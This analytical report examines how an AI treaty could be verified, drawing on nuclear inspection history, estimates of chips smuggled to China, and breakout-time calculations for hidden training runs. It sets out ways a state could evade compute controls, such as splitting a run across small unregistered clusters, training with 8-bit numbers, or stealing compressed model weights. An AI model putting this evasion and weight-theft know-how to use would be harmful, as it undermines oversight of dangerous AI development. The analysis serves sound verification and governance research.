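The list of known programs leaves out any that are still secret. Four known cheats suggest one more undiscovered program if outsiders eventually learn of 80 percent of programs, and four more if they learn of half. No one knows the right percentage. Any missing programs would also lower the estimate of 11 percent a year, because they would add years of concealment without adding discoveries.

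South Africa built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the NPT, took them apart, joined the treaty in 1991 and told the world only in 1993. Other governments had long suspected a weapons program, but they learned the details because President F. W. de Klerk chose to reveal them. If a country quietly gave up a smaller project, it might never enter the historical record. A successful nuclear program is usually revealed by a test explosion, but a government could use a secret AI system for years without producing such an obvious signal.

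Also missing from the record are governments that were tempted to cheat but held back for fear of discovery. Their cases would count in favor of inspections, but they have good reason to keep quiet about them.

Six discoveries are also too few for precise conclusions. Even if they were a random and independent sample, one success for routine inspection in six would be compatible with a true share from under 1 percent to 64 percent. They are neither random nor independent, since the two North Korean discoveries involved the same government, as did the two Iranian ones. Adding Libya, which gave up its weapons program in 2003 after the United States and Britain had penetrated its supply network, and Syria, whose secret reactor Israel bombed in 2007, would strengthen the case for foreign intelligence. But the sample would still cover only a handful of governments, most of them poor or middle-sized,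 and only one superpower. That superpower, the Soviet Union, is the closest match to the United States or China in size and secrecy, and it hid the work of tens of thousands of people for 14 years under a treaty that gave nobody the right to inspect.

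## Comparative studies of nuclear and AI verification

The programs in this record involved uranium, plutonium or microbes, and hidden AI chips may be easier or harder to find. The first detailed comparison of the two problems came from Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, who did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team. Baker reviewed three types of nuclear agreement:

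- Nonproliferation treaties such as the NPT, which the IAEA verifies.
- Arms limitation treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, capped their missiles and bombers. At first they checked each other by satellite, and from the late 1980s also with inspectors.
- Test bans, which governments check mainly with sensors that pick up sound waves, ground tremors and radioactive particles.

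For each type, Baker found that the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure. A network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The three arms limitation treaties with extensive inspections led to only one accusation of serious secret cheating, a US claim that Russia had tested a banned missile.

This sounds much better than six discoveries in 51 years of concealment, mostly because of what Baker counts. The IAEA's failures in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria occurred under the older safeguards, which were not designed to find secret plants. The Additional Protocol has a cleaner record, but Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while applying it. Even if inspectors had caught three out of three attempts, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent, at the usual 95 percent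 confidence.

Baker concludes that the main difficulties of checking AI chips would resemble ones that nuclear inspectors have managed, provided that governments prepare. Engineers need affordable ways to check how a chip is used without exposing its owner's secrets, and governments need to start an incomplete inspection system that they can strengthen quickly when the political will appears.

The case for starting AI inspections small is based on how nuclear inspections grew. The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities and began searching for undeclared ones in the 1990s. Changes that its members could adopt by vote came years sooner than those that national parliaments had to ratify. An AI treaty could likewise let its governing board tighten the rules by vote. But the IAEA took more than thirty years to get from research reactors to the Additional Protocol,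 and a new AI inspectorate may not have that long.

### Chips and fissile material compared

Baker lists several similarities between chips and nuclear equipment, though the differences matter more for a covert program. Both have lawful uses, belong to companies as well as governments, and are suited to counting. Inspecting either can also reveal valuable secrets.

| Property | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Effect on cheating with AI |
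|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few sites hold weapon-usable material | Many companies own thousands of chips | Easier |
| Supply chain | Many countries mine uranium, and several enrich it | A few firms make advanced chips and the machines that produce them | Harder, for now |
| Physical signature | Radiation, and particles that last for years | Heat and power use while running | Easier |
| Copying the product | Each bomb needs its own material | A trained model is a computer file | Easier |
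| Civilian use | Power stations need much lower enrichment than bombs | The same chips do permitted and forbidden work | Easier |
| Amount needed | Roughly constant | Falls as methods improve | Easier each year |

The narrow supply chain for AI chips is the inspectors' one clear advantage. Baker suggests adapting a method from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked everything leaving it that was big enough to hold a banned missile. Inspectors at the gates of a few chip factories could count most of the world's new AI chips. They would have to open far more packages, because a chip is small enough to carry in one hand. The advantage also shrinks if more countries learn to make advanced chips.

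Chips are plentiful, but a cheater needs thousands of them, which makes it easier for inspectors to detect cheating by checking a random sample of the declared stock, as the IAEA does with containers of plutonium. If a country declares 5 million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them, checking 1,150 gives inspectors a 90 percent chance of detecting the removal. To detect it within two months, they would have to repeat the check six times a year. Baker made the same kind of calculation for a world stock of 2.5 billion chips and got 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. Relative to the size of the world economy, that is less than ten times the IAEA's present workload.

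A cheater needs fewer chips each year, whereas a bomb takes about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given model sixfold each year in today's industry. If that rate held for a forbidden model, a cheater who needs 10,000 chips now would need about 1,700 next year and 280 the year after. To keep the same 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to check 6,900 chips next year and 41,000 the year after. A treaty that slowed research would slow this growth. But sampling cannot find chips that were never on the list, like the 10,000 in the hidden building.

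To detect secret programs, inspectors need some physical trace, and nuclear material leaves much more useful traces than AI does. Particles in an enrichment plant can show what workers did there years earlier. Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. A running AI data center uses power and gives off heat, but so does an ordinary data center. After the owner removes the chips, the building looks like any other empty hall.

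Late detection is worse for AI than for nuclear weapons because a trained model can be copied. If each parameter takes two bytes, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. When South Africa gave up its six bombs, the IAEA could compare the uranium it found with the production records, but a government that says it has deleted a forbidden model can't prove that it kept no copy. Limits on chips would still matter if it had kept one, because running the model on a large scale takes many chips.

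Baker counts civilian use as a similarity between nuclear technology and AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, think civilian use makes AI harder to verify, because the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Both views are partly right. Centrifuges can also enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but a laboratory can measure whether the uranium is enriched to 5 percent or 90 percent. Inspectors have no such measurement for a chip, so they have to find out what its owner was computing.

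### Disagreement over the analogy

AI company leaders have often used the nuclear comparison to argue for a new institution. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the IAEA as an example, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on its scale. The article objects that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs fundamentally from nuclear technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

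Nuclear weapons analyst Ankit Panda and political scientist Christopher LaRoche criticized the nuclear analogy for AI in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. In a later podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda 2026), they argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Nuclear safeguards support starting with domestic governance, since the IAEA checks accounts that national authorities first have to collect from plant operators. Similarly, a country can hardly declare its companies' chips to anyone else if it doesn't know where they are. But domestic rules would do little against a covert program that the government itself runs.

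The analogy may also fail because AI rivals could have different incentives from nuclear ones. Daley borrows the methods of arms control but doubts that its strategic logic applies to AI. Some nuclear treaties worked because Washington and Moscow accepted that neither could protect itself from the other's weapons. If an AI lead could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would have no reason to let its rival monitor it. Daley therefore studies a more modest bargain, in which both countries keep developing AI but warn each other of large training runs.

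Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, leaves the question of an "IAEA for AI" aside and goes through 24 of the agency's tools one by one. Three examples show the range:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Krawec's feasibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, papers and other public material | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
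| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | Companies publish audits, incidents and compute use | Medium |
| Itemized list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data center | Low |

The ratings measure how easily someone could set up each tool, not how well it would detect cheating. Independent researchers could build the database without any government's permission, and it might reveal an odd purchase or a group of scientists who had stopped publishing. The hardware list is the basis for any count of declared chips, but it requires an authority that can compel companies to report, and no such authority exists.

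### Checks inside a state and between states

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) warns that people who borrow from nuclear history tend to confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA works inside a state to check that its civilian nuclear program stays civilian. In arms control, states agree on limits with each other and then judge whether what they observe of one another fits them.

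An AI agreement between the United States and China would need elements of both IAEA safeguards and arms control verification. Someone would have to check what companies do with their chips, as the IAEA checks power stations, and each government will want to know whether the other is keeping to the limits. The relevant precedents differ for the two tasks. Neither country has accepted the IAEA's comprehensive inspections, but the United States let Soviet inspectors into its missile bases under a nuclear arms treaty. China has never joined a treaty of that kind, so only the United States has experience with such inspections.

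Panda and McKeon also stress definitions, which determine what counts as cheating. The New START treaty of 2010 counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. A compute threshold raises similar problems. If a developer takes an existing model and trains it further, the treaty has to specify whether the earlier training counts toward the total. If it doesn't count, a developer could exceed the limit in several steps, each of them legal.

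### Who inspects, and how closely

In April 2026 Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre brought together about 60 arms control specialists and students for two days to work with its database of agreements. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues used the database to ask whether governments verify more strictly when weapons are more dangerous. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, whether inspections start automatically, how many stages of a weapon's life they cover, who inspects, and the provisions for satellites and similar national surveillance. They gave the first two features the most weight.

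| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I, 1991 | 58.69 |
| New START, 2010 | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies, 1992 | 36.47 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | 18.82 |
| Antarctica, 1959 | 17.35 |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. But the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers some of the most dangerous weapons in the set, scores near the bottom, while Open Skies, which let countries photograph each other from the air, scores above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues attribute these exceptions to politics. They argue that American and Soviet negotiators could demand equally strict checks from each other, whereas agreements among many countries usually ended up weaker.

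The score is based on the written terms of each agreement, so it can't show how many violations the parties would catch. It also depends on the chosen weights, which readers can change in the study's accompanying tool. None of the four highest-scoring agreements is still in operation, so strict verification did not ensure that they lasted. According to the study, governments are likely to accept AI reporting duties and inspections triggered by an agreed signal much sooner than deep access to models and training data. Those lighter measures would mostly catch violations at declared sites.

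Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same database to study who carries out inspections, examining 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of cases, and inspectors from an international institution account for 4.9 percent. In multilateral treaties, the international inspectors' share is 47.4 percent. The 4.9 percent must represent only a handful of mechanisms, but the difference is large enough to matter even so. Mutual inspection would hardly be practical in a multilateral treaty with a hundred parties.

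Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a treaty partner. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI organization that monitors continuously and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. Unusual compute use would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments tend not to accuse a cheat protected by a great power. These triggers need data, so they would work best at sites already under observation.

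The two Uppsala studies seem to conflict, since the first found the strictest checks in bilateral treaties and the second recommends a multilateral body. A treaty could combine the two approaches by having the United States and China inspect each other while a multilateral body inspects everyone else. Another result may matter more for finding hidden sites. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with satellites and other national surveillance, and all seven that ban concealment, are in bilateral treaties. Such clauses would be new in a worldwide AI treaty, and they would make hiding a data center from satellites a violation in itself.

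Staffing would also be a problem. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred such engineers at $1 million each would cost two thirds of the IAEA's entire 2022 verification budget of roughly $150 million. Counting chips doesn't require such engineers, but judging whether a training run is forbidden might. The rules would also become outdated faster than those for chemical weapons, whose inspection procedures have largely held since 1997, because AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

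### How much doubt governments accept

Panda and McKeon argue that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification. In 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some tremors. American negotiators had once asked for about 20 visits. Khrushchev believed that one of them had since hinted that two to four would be enough, but the negotiator denied it.

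Suppose the seismographs left 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who visited three sites at random would have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven visits would raise that to 7 percent. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to ten, the chances would be 30 and 70 percent. These figures are invented, and they are too low because inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites. Even so, better seismographs could have helped more than four extra visits. Similarly, AI inspectors with a yearly quota of visits and a long list of suspicious buildings could gain more from shortening the list than from a few extra visits.

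The governments never closed the gap, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for almost three decades. To prevent this kind of outcome, Panda and McKeon advise negotiators to avoid worst-case thinking. Officials find this harder the more dangerous a technology is, and no inspection system can rule out every scenario. In the 1980s American officials used a more practical standard, asking whether they would detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the cheater its benefit.

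For AI, it is hard to decide which violations are significant. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a training run just above 10^24 FLOP is a violation, but similar models already exist and such a run would give nobody a decisive advantage. Negotiators could tolerate some doubt about runs of that size. But a leader who thinks one hidden run could produce superintelligence will demand near-certainty, which is reasonable on that premise. Even then, the fair comparison is with having no treaty, in which case governments would know less about each other and every large run would be legal.

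Joint technical work can sometimes reduce the doubt. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty and later accused the Soviets of probably exceeding the limit. Much of the dispute arose because the hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. Analysts who ignored this could think a Soviet explosion was more than twice its real size.

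In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans favored lowering a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens gives the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismographs. The scientists used both methods on the same explosions, so they could compare the results directly instead of arguing about each other's assumptions. The governments agreed on new inspection rules in June 1990, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force that December.

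The experiment deserves only part of the credit, because relations had already improved greatly under Gorbachev, which also made the experiment possible. But it gave negotiators measurements that both sides had helped to make. In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could try to detect a forbidden training run on a test cluster that both sides had agreed to. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange of verification experts and want the technical work to start before a political opening appears. The approach is best suited to monitoring declared sites, since the scientists in 1988 knew exactly where and when each bomb would go off.

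### Precedents between the United States and China

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what the United States and China can learn from their past cooperation. The paper was written by Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. It proposes turning broad safety goals into concrete, checkable claims and discusses doing so through oversight, technical proofs and the computing infrastructure itself. It recommends that the two countries develop methods both can trust, and describes these methods as varying in maturity and needing more testing.

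The United States and China have a limited history of cooperation on arms control technology. Their nuclear weapons laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The exchange ended soon afterward, when a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. AI engineers who share monitoring methods could face similar accusations, especially if they also know how to build frontier models.

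Negotiations over inspection went better in a commercial dispute between the United States and China. For more than a decade, China refused to let American regulators inspect the Chinese firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from the exchanges. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining audit records. The American regulator reported that it chose the files itself and saw them in full. China had accepted foreign inspection of sensitive records in return for something it valued, and both sides had accepted Hong Kong as the location. However, the inspectors already knew which firms they wanted to inspect.

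## Estimates of hidden chips and breakout time

Unlike the audit inspectors in Hong Kong, AI inspectors would start without a complete list of who owns the world's chips. A government could keep chips off the list by leaving them out of its declaration, stockpiling them before the treaty took effect, or smuggling them in. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that states may refuse to open military data centers that contain AI chips. Smuggling has the best public estimates of these routes because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

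### How many chips smugglers took to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That median estimate is roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

Nobody counted these chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the size of the trade separately from its export end and its Chinese end, then combined the results. For the export end, it collected indictments and press investigations about chips that had left legal channels or gone missing. The allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90 percent of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns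 Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Most of the allegations were still unproven in April 2026.

Epoch AI then allowed for false allegations, for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody noticed. The allowance for unnoticed smuggling matters most. Epoch AI's central guess is that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived, the total at that detection rate is 520,000. It would be about 160,000 if outsiders detect 80 percent, and 1.3 million if they detect 10 percent.

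For the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells a year. Journalists in 2024 had found between 70 and 100 dealers, and each plausibly sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export end. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are fairly close. But ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the Center's method for counting dealers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

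These chips are hidden from the US government, but the Chinese government may know about them. Selling them is legal inside China, and many of them probably do ordinary commercial work. Under a treaty, however, American inspectors could not check a Chinese declaration of them against Nvidia's sales records. The detection rate of one quarter may also be too optimistic for a treaty. Epoch AI points out that catching one repeat smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments, but by then a covert program might have finished its training.

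### The global ledger

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, look at the whole world's stock. Drawing on Epoch AI's data, they put it at 20.2 million chips, of which public sources trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. (The paper calls the units chips, but the total fits Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents.)

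Chips that public estimates can't trace to an owner may not be hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from the sellers' reported revenue and assigns the chips to buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and news reports. A small cloud company that never announces its purchases is counted under "Other", although its supplier knows exactly what it bought. Inspectors with access to sales records could therefore trace many of these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for, and treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that large would require a single owner to have acquired nearly all of them.

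Epoch AI can name the owners of 78 percent of the stock but has identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent. Smuggled chips are probably already counted in the stock, under the wrong owner, because it includes everything the manufacturers sold. Adding 660,000 smuggled chips to the untraced ones would therefore count many chips twice.

The ledger helps show how the chips are distributed, but it is far too coarse to rule out a covert program, because a cheater with 20,000 H100s would hold only about 0.1 percent of the world's stock. But if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow after the treaty took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors would need to search for hidden chips mainly at the beginning.

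### From chips to breakout time

Once a cheater has its chips, the length of the training run follows from a simple division:

breakout time = preparation + training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that developers achieve in practice. Parshall works through a run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of the run in the hidden building. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and Parshall assumes 40 percent utilization. For 20,000 chips, the calculation is

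10^27 ÷ (20,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about five months.

These estimates depend heavily on the number format used in training. The earlier figures for the hidden building assumed 16-bit numbers, but an H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast. If the building's engineers could train entirely with 8-bit numbers, their 10,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months instead of almost ten. At a 50 percent yearly detection rate, inspectors' chance of finding the building in time would fall from 44 to 24 percent. If the program achieved 20 percent utilization instead of 40, the run would take twice as long, and inspectors would have more time to find the building.

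Breakout time also depends on how much training compute a treaty allows. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set a fixed limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP, another proposal sets the limit at 10^25, and two set it at 10^27. Parshall's 20,000 chips would pass those limits in 18 hours, a week and two years respectively. Nobody knows which of these amounts of training, if any, would produce a system worth violating the treaty for.

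Preparation can take as long as training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track the construction of a large data center in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents, was running 20 months later. A state that already had the chips and an empty factory with a large power supply could start much sooner.

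A cheater might also spread the run over many small sites. Parshall considers sites of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. Each site must hold a full copy of the model in its chips' memory, which the draft also limits. A cheater who kept to the memory limit would have to train a smaller model for much longer to get the same performance. Matching the 10^27 run within two years would then take 33,838 sites with about 540,000 chips. If the cheater secretly added memory, 1,313 sites and 21,000 chips would be enough. The memory limit would make a scattered program much more expensive if inspectors could enforce it.

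### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one successful training run. Before that run, researchers must test their methods, and some large runs fail. If experiments and failures took three times as much compute as the final run, Parshall's two years would become eight. The proportion varies between projects, though better data is starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers. These companies explore many ideas and serve many customers, so a covert program copying known methods could probably use a smaller share of its compute for experiments.

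Unreliable equipment adds further delays. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes the software for Huawei's AI chips as poorly documented and prone to crashes. Huawei sent teams of engineers to major customers to keep their systems running. A covert program would have to tell such engineers about its work or keep its systems running without them.

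Using the finished model also takes compute. Barnett notes that a model whose training needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of a few. A cluster that small might be enough to search one target's software for weaknesses, but replacing a large research staff would take many copies. By the rules of thumb used earlier, a 10^27 FLOP training run would produce a model with about 3 trillion parameters. At a tenth of their peak 16-bit speed, 20,000 H100s could run roughly 6,000 copies of it, each writing 50 tokens a second. Designs that use only part of the model for each token would allow more copies. Chips running these copies could not train a successor at the same time.

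### The falling compute requirement

Better training methods reduce the numerator in the formula. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but its results range from no improvement to fiftyfold. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, Epoch first had to measure how much extra compute helps when the method stays the same. It had enough data to do this for only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two of them imply that the compute needed falls four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold.

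The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range of two to six times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16 to 60 times for developers who are catching up with an existing capability. One reader objects in a reply that this result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less. The objection is sound for progress at the frontier, but a covert program might be trying to match an existing model. If that model was inefficient, the program would also need far less compute to match it.

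Within a few years, these rates produce very different estimates. The table starts with Parshall's 20,000 H100s running for two years and shows how many H100s would achieve the same result later.

| Yearly fall in required compute | H100s needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Parshall's assumption under a treaty) | 13,300 | 8,900 | 18 |
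| 3 times | 6,700 | 2,200 | 6.5 |
| 6 times (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 3,300 | 560 | 4 |
| 60 times (the highest catch-up estimate) | 330 | 6 | 1.7 |

No one knows whether any of these rates would hold for so long. But if the sixfold rate did, a cluster small enough to escape registration could do the training after four years. Barnett warns that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

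A cap on training might slow the fall in the compute needed to train AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023. Developers replaced an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so the measured progress may have been fast partly because developers were enlarging their runs about fourfold each year. If a treaty stopped that growth, improvements of this kind would bring smaller gains. The model by Whitfill and colleagues also predicts slower progress.

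This evidence mostly concerns the first stage of training and does not establish how a compute cap would affect reinforcement learning. Methods that researchers have already published would also remain available under a cap. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would require some limits on research. If AI systems could do the research, limits on human researchers would achieve much less.

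Negotiators could also define the limit by what a model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and other measurements. Such a limit would not need to change each time someone found a way to reach the same loss with less compute. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and inspectors could apply the limit only to models they knew about.

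### The longest run worth starting

Improving methods also limit how long a patient cheater should train. If hardware, algorithms and spending together raise the value of each month's training by 64 percent a year, a program that wants the best possible model three years from now should wait about a year and then train for about two. Starting immediately gives it three years of training at today's value. Waiting a year gives it two years of training, each worth 1.64 times as much, for a total of 3.3. Waiting two years leaves one year of training, worth 2.7.

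The general formula is

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (ln h + ln a + ln s)

where h, a and s are the yearly growth factors for hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Parshall's treaty assumptions give the two years mentioned earlier. For today's industry, Parshall uses 1.37, 3 and 3.5, and the limit falls to about four and a half months.

The formula applies to a cheater who can buy better chips later. A cheater with a fixed stock of hidden chips gains only from better algorithms. If algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient each year, its longest useful training run is about two and a half years. If algorithmic research stopped completely, there would be no limit.

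Slower research would make a small hidden stock useful for longer. In four and a half months, 20,000 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 10^27 in two years. But a longer run also gives inspectors more time to find it. If they had a 50 percent chance of detecting a run each year, they would have a 75 percent chance of finding the two-year run before it finished, but only a 23 percent chance of finding the shorter one. The treaty probably gains more from the higher chance of detection than it loses from the extra computation.

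### Starting from someone else's model

A cheater can start from an existing model instead of random parameters, either by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, or by stealing a closed one. How much time this saves depends on what the cheater wants to build. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so starting from it would save at most 0.4 percent of a run of 10^27 FLOP. But if a little extra training is enough to give an existing model the forbidden ability, starting from that model saves almost all of the training.

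The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, meant to close this gap, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could exceed that limit in about three months with 8-bit numbers, or six months with 16-bit ones. The limit would therefore be very hard to enforce against a small group that kept its work secret.

Stealing a frontier model could save much more, and the files are not especially large. Barnett puts the weights, or parameters, of the top open models at around one terabyte. Copying that much data over an ordinary 100-megabit connection would take 22 hours, or about two hours if the data were compressed tenfold. Barnett cites a 2026 study by Brown and colleagues on how aggressive compression makes such theft easier. Training also creates many copies of the weights on different machines, so a thief has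 more places to find them. An insider at the company would have a large advantage over an outside hacker.

Recent cases involve attempts to take other forms of AI technology. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Neither case involved stolen weights, so they provide little evidence of how often a state could obtain a whole model. They show that insiders can take technical secrets and that rivals will go to some trouble to copy a model's abilities from outside.

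A thief who stole a model that already had the forbidden capability would not need a training run, so breakout would take only as long as the theft and setting up a few chips. If everyone obeyed the treaty, no such model would exist. The danger would come mainly from models companies trained before the treaty began and from other covert programs.

### What different actors could do

The table shows the formula's results for several stocks of chips, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization. The times exclude preparation and experiments, and those for the smuggled chips assume that someone could gather them all in one network.

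| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unregistered cluster in the draft | 16 | 250 years | 2,500 years |
| One large gray-market order | 2,000 | 2 years | 20 years |
| Parshall's example | 20,000 | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 18 days | 6 months |
| All chips smuggled to China, median estimate | 660,000 | 2 days | 3 weeks |
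| Colossus 2, the largest AI data center | 1,475,000 | 1 day | 10 days |

China's largest sites have far less computing capacity than the largest American ones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Horinger had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two weeks later, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers the share to about 5.5 percent.

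The gap in chip production is even wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, holds Huawei back. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the usable memory that China will make in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

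This gap would put China at a severe disadvantage in an open breakout, but it would matter much less to a covert program. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the country has about 2 million, and Parshall's run would need only 1 percent of them. A secret Chinese program might also use smuggled Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that Chinese developers still favored Nvidia for training, and that Huawei's disclosed runs had used only several thousand chips.

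The United States has far more chips to hide, but most of them belong to companies. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government project could take 20,000 of their chips without noticeably changing the total. Keeping the project secret would be harder, because the company's managers, engineers and accountants would see that the chips were gone.

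For a poor, isolated state, acquiring 20,000 H100-equivalents would be a national project. The first building at Horinger has about that much computing capacity. It cost an estimated $1.6 billion and has 42 megawatts of power for its computers alone. Money may not be the main obstacle, as the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Buying the chips would take many risky transactions. One Chinese dealer described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, so the state would need about 80 orders of that size. An order of about 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, although Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

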